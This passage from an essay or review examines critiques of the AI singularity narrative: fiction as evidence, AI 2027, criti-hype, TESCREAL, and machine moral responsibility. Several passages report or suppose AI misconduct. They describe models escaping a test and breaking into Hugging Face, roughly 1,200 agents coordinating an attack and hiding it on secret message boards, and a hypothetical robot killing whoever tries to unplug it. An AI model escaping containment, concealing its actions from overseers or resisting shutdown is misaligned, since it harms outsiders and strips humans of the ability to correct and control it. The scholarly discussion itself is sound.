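None of these arguments uses a novel or film as evidence. Chalmers mentions Campbell's *The Last Evolution* in a footnote, as a forerunner of the idea. Yudkowsky (2007) goes further in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* and treats the use of fiction as a mistake in reasoning. He complains that more than half the time, when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He says they treat these stories as historical cases, as if the events had already happened on some other planet, even though they don't believe the stories are true.

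His main objection is that a story cannot express uncertainty. In his parody, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus with 45%. A real storyteller has to choose one weapon and then each event that follows, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Films also influence which questions people ask. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who would win a war between people and machines, and may never ask what other kinds of machine are possible. Yudkowsky admits that he has been drawn into arguing from fiction himself. In an argument about brain implants, someone cited a character from one of Vinge's novels who did not seem very powerful despite advanced technology. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

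*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is hard to judge by this standard because it is a forecast in the form of a story. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In its scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the forecast a "detailed fictional scenario".

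Unlike a film, the project is meant as a forecast, and Kokotajlo has a forecasting record that others can check. He and his colleagues describe the scenario as their best guess and say that they drew on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. An earlier forecast of his, made more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, got many things wrong by the team's own account, but it anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

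Even so, the AI 2027 scenario follows a single line of events, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to any story in that form. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts the point. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, and argues that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. He says the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. A median is the middle of a range of possible dates, and a story with a single timeline doesn't show that range.

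The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material "in an engaging style", and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit him with the fun parts of the story. His style probably won *AI 2027* readers, but it also makes the details easier to remember than the uncertainty. Using the scenario to find testable claims meets Yudkowsky's standard, but citing its plot as a reason to believe that events will go that way does not.

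Yudkowsky's book with Soares combines argument with vivid scenarios of extinction, partly to explain how a program inside a computer could kill anyone. A story can help with that question because one coherent route is enough to show that this is possible. Making the story more vivid does not show how probable that route is.

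## The case that the narrative distracts and serves the companies

Critics of the singularity narrative often say both that it draws attention away from the harm AI systems already do and that it benefits the companies that build those systems. Either accusation could be true without the other. For example, philosophers could spend ten years on a question that distracts them from more urgent ones without making any company money. A company could also raise billions on the promise of superintelligence while regulators policed biased hiring software as before. The two accusations need different evidence. Critics who allege distraction have to show that people would otherwise have worked on something more urgent, while those who allege benefit have to show that companies gained something and that the narrative helped them get it.

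### Agency without intelligence

In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022) compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. Some people panic about monsters in the room, but Floridi would rather turn on the light, because he expects to find furniture that people could trip over.

Floridi argues that AI has separated agency from intelligence. By agency he means the ability to complete a task successfully, without moral responsibility. People used to assume that anything able to play chess well must be clever. Machines now beat chess masters, and he says they do it without understanding, intentions or any other mental states. They have vast amounts of data, and people have filled the world with sensors and devices that suit them. On this view, a Go program differs from a human player in the way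 a dishwasher differs from a person washing dishes by hand.

If that is right, today's machines are not on the way to superintelligence. Floridi puts their intelligence at zero, like that of an abacus, and points out that adding more zeros still gives zero. He accepts that an ultraintelligent machine would put people in deep trouble, but says the same of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Saying that such a machine *could* appear only means that the idea contains no contradiction, so Floridi asks for evidence from computer science that it is even remotely plausible. He does not accept growth curves as evidence, and illustrates the problem with a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30 and calculated that, at that rate, turkeys would be larger than the planet within 6,000 years.

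Floridi used to find singularity talk funny but now finds it "irresponsibly distracting". He sees it as a worry for people in rich societies who forget that 2.2 billion others lack safely managed drinking water. He is equally impatient with "AItheists", his name for people who conclude that because computers cannot think, there is nothing to discuss. The work he wants done includes sharing the benefits of automation, with society bearing the costs, and stopping companies and governments from using prediction to undermine people's freedom.

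Floridi's forecast now looks wrong. In the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, he saw no reason to expect foreseeable computer science to produce anything resembling an intelligent machine. By Chalmers's standard, which considers only behaviour, such machines arrived within a few years.

His theory of agency has held up better, but it does not support his conclusion. If machines can succeed at tasks without intelligence, they may also be able to write software, break into computers or design better machines without it. Chalmers's argument requires only that they can do such things. A machine that designed better successors without understanding anything would be hardly less worrying than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

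The comparison with drinking water also applies too broadly. Sanitation is more urgent than almost everything in AI ethics, including most of Floridi's own list, and a philosopher who stops studying superintelligence will probably not work on sanitation instead. To show that superintelligence is a distraction, a critic has to compare it with the other subjects that the same people might study.

### When an "if" becomes a duty

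A more careful version of the distraction charge came from a debate about nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, criticised ethicists who discussed immortality and brain-to-machine communication as if both were about to arrive. He named the mistake after the "if and then" sentences that produce it. The first half of such a sentence suggests that some technology may be possible. The second half describes a consequence that requires attention now, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical.

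One of his examples is research on ageing. It is fair to say that if doctors could ever abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who questions the research today, however unlikely it is to succeed, is already complicit in murder. Another example is the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, lawmakers need to change the criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible.

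Nordmann describes several ways in which people drop the "if" from claims about future technology. One is to extend a trend. Patients who could not move had sent 2 bits a minute through brain-computer interfaces in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and the draft minutes of a workshop on the interfaces included the suggestion that such patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another is to shift the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI involves a big assumption, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses Bostrom of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compares the move to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists. His criticism is a little harsh, since people can consider a possibility without giving it even odds.

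Nordmann argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that speculative debates divert it from present problems. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, which changes patients' movement and mood as soon as it is switched on. He contrasts this with global warming, where people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

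Philosophers who defend speculation reply that a ban on discussing unlikely scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance at the stage when it could still change what they build. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also supports preparing for some very unlikely events if the damage would be severe enough. On this view, ethicists should choose topics by how much good their attention can do, and how remote a scenario is matters only as part of that judgment. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position in between. He accepts speculation about future technology if people are clear about how little they know, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

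Nordmann made an exception that matters more now than it did in 2007. He thought ethicists could recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging its likelihood, for example by checking whether it is used to justify currently funded research. Superintelligence would have had difficulty passing that test then, but it passes easily now that several of the world's best-funded companies say they are trying to build it. Under Nordmann's rule, ethicists may therefore discuss it, but they should first ask who is making this promise about the future and why anyone should accept it.

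### Testing the charge of distraction

Most critics make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely spell out the steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from such sources, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

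- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI systems that may exist later.

A second premise says that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise in AI investment, though funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to reach $25.2 billion. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rush to develop and deploy AI then raised the fear. Even if the fear had brought in money, some of that money could have paid for work on present harms. They concede that executives are prominent in the debate, but note that academics, politicians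 and members of civil society groups also signed the statement on existential risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation.

This is a good account of what the critics have left unproved, but it does not show that they are wrong. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and the fear could then have taken time away from other subjects. The reconstruction also shows how the two accusations are mixed together. More investment and more influence for executives benefit companies, but a critic could prove both without finding any neglected harm. Counts of news stories, research grants and laws would be better evidence of where attention went.

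One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the argument closely, but the request for evidence of causation is still reasonable after that check.

### Believers and beneficiaries

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what human minds can. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their 2024 paper on the question. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share members, and many of their followers look forward to enhanced humans, settlements in space or enormous future populations. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of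 AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, whose supporters hoped to improve humanity by breeding people they considered superior. They see the singularity narrative as part of a belief system, and argue that the promise of utopia helps explain both the money behind AGI and the indifference to people harmed by existing systems.

The account explains why some people worked on AGI for years before there was any money in it, which greed alone does not. It has more trouble explaining what believers do. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, fairly asks whether the label is informative. Yudkowsky has been a rationalist and a singularitarian for decades, and he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Beliefs that lead one person to build superintelligence and another to campaign against it cannot be the whole reason for building it. An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true. Francis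 Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation to statistics, and statisticians still use it.

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025) puts much more weight on profit. O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, makes both accusations. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building AI cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need a great deal of capital, few rules and the authority to decide alone. In his account, this reasoning also makes it hard for companies to stop, because each can point to a less careful rival, as in Vinge's argument from competition, and going faster comes to look like the safe choice.

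O'Sullivan also argues that investors may overlook ordinary measures such as profit if they think a company is building humanity's last invention. He adds that forecasts placing AGI five to twenty years away can justify spending now without anyone having to answer for them soon. Meanwhile, he writes, handheld devices set the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

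O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. This shows who had power over the company, but not that the narrative gave them that power, and O'Sullivan himself says that companies set the rhetoric aside when it conflicts with their interests.

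Another of his examples counts against the claim that the narrative protects large companies from regulation. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI applied its strongest requirements only to very large models, whose makers had to give technical information to the government. Those makers were the companies that supposedly benefit from the narrative. Large firms may prefer rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but that is a different argument.

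*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) made this charge before the present boom. It called the pursuit of general AI a "mechanism of corporate sovereignty", meaning that it helps to establish the corporation as the highest authority in social life. The paper is mainly about Kurzweil's hopeful version of the singularity, in which people merge with machines and avoid death. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) suggests more tentatively that people still discuss AGI partly because of business motives and partly because of the films they have seen.

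### Criticism that advertises the product

The technology historian Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype" explains how companies could profit from a frightening story as well as a hopeful one. He uses the term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises them. Someone who warns that a company's product may conquer the world is also telling people that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

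In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), law professor Kate Klonick applies the idea to OpenAI's announcement that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. She argues that OpenAI described its failure with awe, so that the apology also served as an advertisement shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. She does not think OpenAI staged the incident. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and one security specialist called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." OpenAI then enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives selected organisations access to the same models' defensive abilities.

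Klonick worries that lawmakers will solve the wrong problem. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems or pay penalties of up to $20 million a day. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and clear liability when a test harms outsiders, none of which requires a belief in superintelligence.

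Writing in July, she concluded that the models got out because someone had failed to secure them. A month later, independent researchers reported on the attack that followed. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, describes their findings. About 1,200 AI agents had coordinated the attack, planning it and the attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Futrelle says the agents did not show superhuman intelligence, which makes them an uncomfortable example of Floridi's agency without intelligence.

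The system was open to attack, and the attack was also more serious than the first announcement suggested. A reader who had dismissed OpenAI's account as hype would have been right about the company's motives but would have underestimated the danger. Criti-hype is a useful diagnosis when a critic's only source for an alarming claim is the company that gains from it, but it is less convincing once outsiders have examined the evidence.

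### Two essays about an unavoidable future

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) studies how companies make their preferred future seem unavoidable. Barkett borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from the study of science and society, where it means a shared vision of a desirable future, achieved through science and technology, that institutions perform in public until people stop noticing its assumptions.

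Barkett examines two essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published on their own websites in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about 10,000. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how wording, framing and omissions create authority. He first studies the structure of each essay, including its treatment of risk, and then compares the two. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with different attitudes to risk, he reasons that any features the essays share probably owe something to the companies' shared position.

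Barkett finds four shared techniques. In "self-exemption", the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei says he dislikes grandiose talk about AI, then predicts doubled lifespans and cures for most mental illness. In "teleological naturalization", the writer makes a series of commercial decisions look like a stage of history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of rival theories and expensive bets to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett calls that phrase passive. It is grammatically active, but it does leave out everyone who made the decisions.

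"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and immediately presenting it as part of the good news. Altman mentions lost jobs, but says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do and that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that only companies like the writer's own can deliver, without discussing competitors, investors or revenue. Amodei, for example, names Anthropic only twice in his essay.

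Barkett acknowledges that his method can show what the essays are designed to do, but not whether readers believed them. He also has no comparable company that wrote differently. An essay by someone with no product to sell would be a useful comparison, because campaigners of every kind admit a difficulty and then continue to argue their case. Barkett says that a real caveat would narrow the claims that follow it, and that Amodei's do not. Yet Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of physical experiments and the shortage of data. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes the predictions look calculated, but a reader could just as well take it as the kind of caveat he asks for.

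Both essays are hopeful, which matters more for the accusation that the narrative benefits companies. Amodei deliberately avoids what he calls "sci-fi baggage", and neither writer describes people losing control of machines. Barkett therefore has good evidence that two companies present AGI as inevitable and themselves as necessary to it, but this evidence doesn't settle whether companies also gain when people expect AGI to kill them.

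### Warnings that companies may not welcome

The fact that someone gains from a claim is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false, and people on every side of this debate have something to gain. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among the people who said that current problems deserve full attention and that predictions about future AI are speculative. Meta also builds AI, so if a company's profit discredited whatever it said, Clegg's support would discredit the distraction argument.

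Some investors strongly dislike the warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with texts from Gebru's institute and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Andreessen treats regulation and pessimism as enemies of progress. Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence, which would ruin the plans of every company that hopes to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a belief in inevitability in both camps, and a matching fatalism among some critics of present harms, who write as though the damage were too deeply rooted for regulation to fix. This last finding does not fit their sample very well, because in the text they chose from Gebru's institute, people remain free to refuse a harmful system.

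The same story can therefore help or hurt a company, depending on the conclusion drawn from it. Claiming to be the careful developer of a coming superintelligence attracts investors, but a warning that someone must stop the companies may bring in the government. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, gave such a warning. Futrelle quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The accusation set off new demands in Washington. Neither company can have wanted it as marketing, although Coxon still assumed that they might succeed.

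Writing in *The Nation*, Futrelle distrusts technology companies much as O'Sullivan does, but urges readers to feel the fear that O'Sullivan calls a strategy for power, and to regulate aggressively. Futrelle relies partly on industry insiders, whom Vinsel would tell readers to treat with care. They include Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Coxon gave up a job to speak out, while Hubinger still works for a company that markets itself as taking such dangers seriously. That difference may affect how much a reader trusts their sincerity, but it doesn't show whether the 10% estimate is right.

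## The case that the narrative hides the people responsible

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he named two companies and said what he thought they were doing wrong. By contrast, the singularity narrative is usually about a machine that wakes up, redesigns itself and escapes, and it leaves out the people who built, sold and ran the machine. Some critics object to this omission as much as to the forecast, because they think it leads the public to watch the machine instead of asking its makers for an explanation.

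Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, and Mario Verdicchio, of the University of Bergamo, make this objection in two papers. *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) describes two errors. People confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of human beings, and they overlook everyone who designs, deploys and runs an AI system. Johnson and Verdicchio call the second error sociotechnical blindness. *AI Anxiety*, a shorter paper, adds a third error, a mistaken picture of how technology develops.

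### Two kinds of autonomy

Johnson and Verdicchio explain machine autonomy with a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. When two companies tie, one version of the program asks its owner to choose, while another picks the older company, the first alphabetically, or one at random. The version that doesn't ask is more autonomous because it selects its action while running, based on the conditions it meets. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance, so it is merely automatic.

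Human autonomy is the capacity to make decisions, choose and act. Philosophers have long connected it with freedom and morality, since a person, unlike a leaf turning towards the sun, can keep a promise because they think they ought to. Johnson and Verdicchio think that when non-experts hear of an "autonomous" machine, they imagine something with free will and interests of its own, and conclude that no programming could control it. Johnson and Verdicchio base this on a handful of passages by other scholars and have no survey of the public to support it.

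Johnson and Verdicchio also distinguish having a will from being hard to predict. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may not know which room it is in, because nobody is watching it, but can be sure that it won't climb the wall. They say the same of machines that learn. They point out that a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users learned new things to say, but did not learn to use internet banking.

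That reassurance is less convincing now. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs may reach anything connected to the internet, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did something much closer to robbing a bank than to repeating a slur. Explaining what they did doesn't require crediting them with free will, so the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy still holds. But it doesn't support Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that the public's fear is misdirected, because a machine with only the engineer's kind of autonomy may still be dangerous and hard to stop.

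### The people around the machine

Johnson and Verdicchio use "AI system" to mean a program or robot, which they call a computational artefact, together with the people who work with it and the institutions that give its operations a purpose and a meaning. They want people to stop treating the artefact as the whole of the AI. A military drone may select a target and fire without further instructions, but someone still decided to launch it, someone monitors it, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments regard it as one.

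Johnson and Verdicchio test this on an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. They ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" A robot that plays chess needs to move pieces on a board. To stab someone, it would also need an arm that can hold a knife, sensors that can find a human body, and software that connects them.

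The question is a good one for a robot but a weaker one for software, which can get people to act for it, as the AI in *Neuromancer* does by hiring them. Human responsibility is also easier to see in the example than Johnson and Verdicchio suggest. Whoever wrote the robot's goal made a design mistake by failing to rule out murder, and Omohundro was warning designers. In Bostrom's paperclip scenario, too, a person chose the goal carelessly. Johnson and Verdicchio partly concede this when they say that one might take such scenarios as cautionary tales about how not to design AI.

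They argue that futuristic stories skip to the end of technological development. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as they summarise it, a machine keeps getting better at improving itself, plans in secret and then attacks humanity. They compare a superintelligence that runs without people to a stock exchange where programs keep trading after all the investors and companies have gone. Before any such machine could exist, people would have to decide what research to fund, what hardware to build and which tasks to hand over to machines, and so "no future development is inevitable simply from the nature of computation."

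This is a strong reply to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable but a weak one to the claim that it is dangerous, and Johnson and Verdicchio hardly mean it to answer the second. They accept that careless people could build AI that gets out of human control, and that switching it off would be more disruptive the more society depended on it. Good said something similar in 1970. They differ from him mainly in telling worried readers to "follow the humans."

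But tracing a machine back to a human does not settle who is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most theories share: the person's action helped cause the outcome, they could have known what might follow, and they were free to act differently. Johnson and Verdicchio's tracing argument establishes only the first. The people who taught the engineers arithmetic also meet that condition, and nobody would blame them for the machine.

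### Why people see a moral agent in a machine

Many people, including computer scientists, fear machines' ambitions or worry about unplugging them, which is odd if machines are only artefacts. *Just an Artifact*, a paper by Bryson and Kime that opens with Vinge's prediction of the end of the human era, offers an explanation. People feel obligations towards those they identify with, usually most strongly towards their families and then towards neighbours and others like themselves. Until recently, other animals were the things most like human beings, so people defined humanity by language, mathematics and reason, which animals lack. Computers now have some of each, so by that definition a computer looks more human than a dog does, although the dog can be hungry or afraid.

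Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, and her co-author Philip Kime see two dangers in this habit. People may misjudge what a machine can do because they take it for a member of society, or they may give it too much weight in moral decisions. The habit also produces fear, because human beings are intelligent and many of them want power, so they expect anything intelligent to want it too. But Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, contained no representation of power or human society. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have disabled computers around the world by using up their processing time, but Bryson and Kime say a worm no more intends this than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

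This is a convincing account of stories about robot revolt, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which doesn't depend on a desire for power. If anything, the worm supports Bostrom's thesis, since it took resources from people without wanting anything.

Bryson and Kime think the real danger of AI is carelessness or malice by the people who control it, as with factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. They approve of how credit card companies use machine learning, where a program flags an unusual purchase and an employee telephones the customer to check. They conclude that there is no singularity. They think the future looks terrifying partly because people compare it with the present and leave out the gradual change in between.

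They expected familiarity to end the confusion, so that children would one day tell an artificial companion from a friend as easily as they tell a painted portrait from one. That looks optimistic now, because an artificial companion can reply, unlike a portrait, and language was the first human trait on their list.

### Three ways the story could change the question

Taken together, these criticisms suggest that the singularity narrative could distort the debate about responsibility in three ways:

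- It can replace the question "Who answers for this system?" with "Will it become a person?"
- It can make agency look all or nothing, so that a machine must be either a mere tool or somebody.
- It can postpone the whole question until some future machine exists.

There is some evidence that philosophers drift towards the question of personhood. Johnson and Powers write in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* that claims that computers might become moral agents generally lead to debates about the nature of intelligence and agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, used HAL 9000 as his test case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thought in 1997 that many computers already behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, but that a computer could be held morally responsible only if it could also reflect on them, as HAL could. This is a reasonable theory of guilt,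 but the computers of 1997 didn't meet its conditions, so people were still to blame for what those computers did, and the theory doesn't help to decide which people.

As for postponement, Müller complains that the press often writes as if the only ethical issues were those that future technology will bring. He does not single out the singularity, which is just one of the subjects that could encourage this. Nobody in this literature has counted how often any of the three distortions occurs, so they remain plausible suspicions. The work of several philosophers with no interest in superintelligence shows that these distortions can be avoided.

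### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call a machine a moral agent without calling it a person. This is the same Floridi who later dismissed ultraintelligent machines as a distraction. Floridi and Sanders ask for three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
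- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a thing has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. A hospital program that adjusts drug doses based on earlier results seems to a nurse to change its rules with experience, but an engineer who can read the learning procedure may see one fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold on what the observer can measure, such as a maximum dose in the hospital. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. "Evil" is a strong word for a program that has exceeded the maximum dose once, but an inspector can check whether the definition applies.

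Floridi and Sanders call such an agent accountable but not responsible. They compare it to a dog, which can rescue someone or ruin a carpet, and which people train and correct without thinking it deserves blame. People can likewise modify or delete a badly behaved program. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) quotes the conclusion Floridi and Sanders draw: "We can stop the regress of looking for the responsible individual".

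The philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into grades in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of them. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built honesty and security into the way it works. An explicit ethical agent uses a model of ethics to work out what would be right in a given situation. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and can justify them, much as people do. Moor thought it an open empirical question whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. His scheme helps counter all-or-nothing thinking, because people can decide what to require of a cash machine without answering that question.

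Johnson considers the regress that Floridi and Sanders want to stop the most important part of the inquiry. In a 2006 paper that the encyclopedia summarises, she grants that computers have moral relevance and carry the intentions of their designers and users. But she denies that they are moral agents, because they have no mental states and no purposes that come from freedom. If people treat a program as an independent agent, they stop looking at the forces that shape it and lose opportunities to intervene. They also leave open who should deal with a faulty program and who should make amends.

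*Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) replies directly to Floridi and Sanders. According to Behdadi and Munthe, it classes computers as prosthetics, which are never the true source of their own actions. Someone who hits a neighbour with an artificial arm, for example, can't blame the arm. These critics therefore have a practical concern that an investigator who treats a computer as a suspect may overlook the people responsible for it.

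Floridi and Sanders also worry that, in practice, people who insist on finding a guilty human may settle on whoever is nearest, such as the junior engineer who made the last change. Responsibility can be hard to trace because teams write software, often from components of uncertain origin, and some programs are generated by other programs. Accepting that a program can be the source of a harm removes some of the pressure to find a person to blame.

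Several philosophers have also objected to Johnson's argument that computers can't be moral agents because they will always be products of human behaviour, directly or indirectly. They point out that parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, yet the child can still become a moral agent. This is a fair objection to her claim about what machines could become, but it doesn't address the practical claim about who is responsible. When children grow up, society holds them responsible instead of their parents. Nobody has worked out how a company's product could take over responsibility in this way, or what it could offer the people it had harmed.

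### Lifts, toy dogs and the responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap*, published by Andreas Matthias in 2004, describes machines that nobody seems to be responsible for, without assuming superintelligence. With ordinary products, the manufacturer states what a device will do, and the person who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control in both cases, and Matthias argues that neither case covers learning machines, because they keep changing their own rules after they leave the factory.

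One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of a tall building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. In another, an improved version of Sony's toy dog AIBO learns to gallop because it saves battery power, then gallops into a small child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to deserve the blame, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

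Matthias describes how programmers lost control in stages. They once wrote every line of a program and could find any error in it. With neural networks, they train a system whose stored knowledge they cannot read. With reinforcement learning, they have to let the system make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error while people are using it. In genetic programming, software evolves by variation and selection, producing what Matthias calls "a machine that programs itself". All these techniques were in use by 2004, in systems far from human-like intelligence.

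Johnson and Verdicchio call the responsibility gap a fallacy. They argue that the designers who gave the toy dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They are surely right about the toy dog, because anyone can foresee that a galloping robot will run into something. Matthias sets the standard too high when he asks whether the maker could have predicted the machine's specific behaviour in the situation where it did harm. The owner of a real dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but people hold the owner responsible because the owner knows that dogs bite.

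This leaves a smaller responsibility gap, for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, and that gap may be acceptable. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth whose remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

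A person can believe in the gap without overlooking companies. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### When one system designs another

Self-design is the hardest test for all these views. Suppose a software company runs an AI system, A, rented from a laboratory. It asks A for a program to sort telephone calls to medical clinics by urgency. A designs the program, B, trains it on old calls, tests it and writes the test report. A clinic buys B. B has learned from the old calls that people who hang up within seconds are seldom seriously ill, so it puts them at the end of the queue. A man having a stroke calls, cannot speak, and hangs up. Nobody calls him back for six hours, and the delay leaves him disabled.

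No employee chose the rule about short calls or knew that it existed. People nevertheless made several decisions:

- The laboratory decided what A could do without asking permission.
- The company decided that A should design medical software, and told it what counted as success.
- The company let A test its own product.
- The clinic let B order the queue, with no nurse checking the calls at the end of it.

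Johnson and Verdicchio considered this kind of case. They write that a machine's goal may come from another machine, but that one can always trace it back to a human designer's choice. Their wider unit of analysis is more useful here because it includes the test report, the contract and the missing nurse. An engineer who examined only B's code would find a rule about short calls but nobody responsible.

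The company's action helped to cause the harm, and it was free to act differently. It is less clear that the company knew enough to be blamed. It had no idea that B would demote short calls, but it did know that B would learn rules nobody had read and that some callers would be very ill. Its ignorance is a poor excuse, because it could have asked a doctor to try to fool the program before the clinic used it and chose not to.

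Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, reach a similar conclusion about programs that rewrite themselves. They imagine an agent with a "fully modifiable table" that lets it change any of the rules that control it. They argue that its designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even if the agent learns and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. In this case the designer is the laboratory that built A, but the company that chose A for a medical job and skipped the tests looks more blameworthy. The argument about designers gives no way to divide responsibility between the two.

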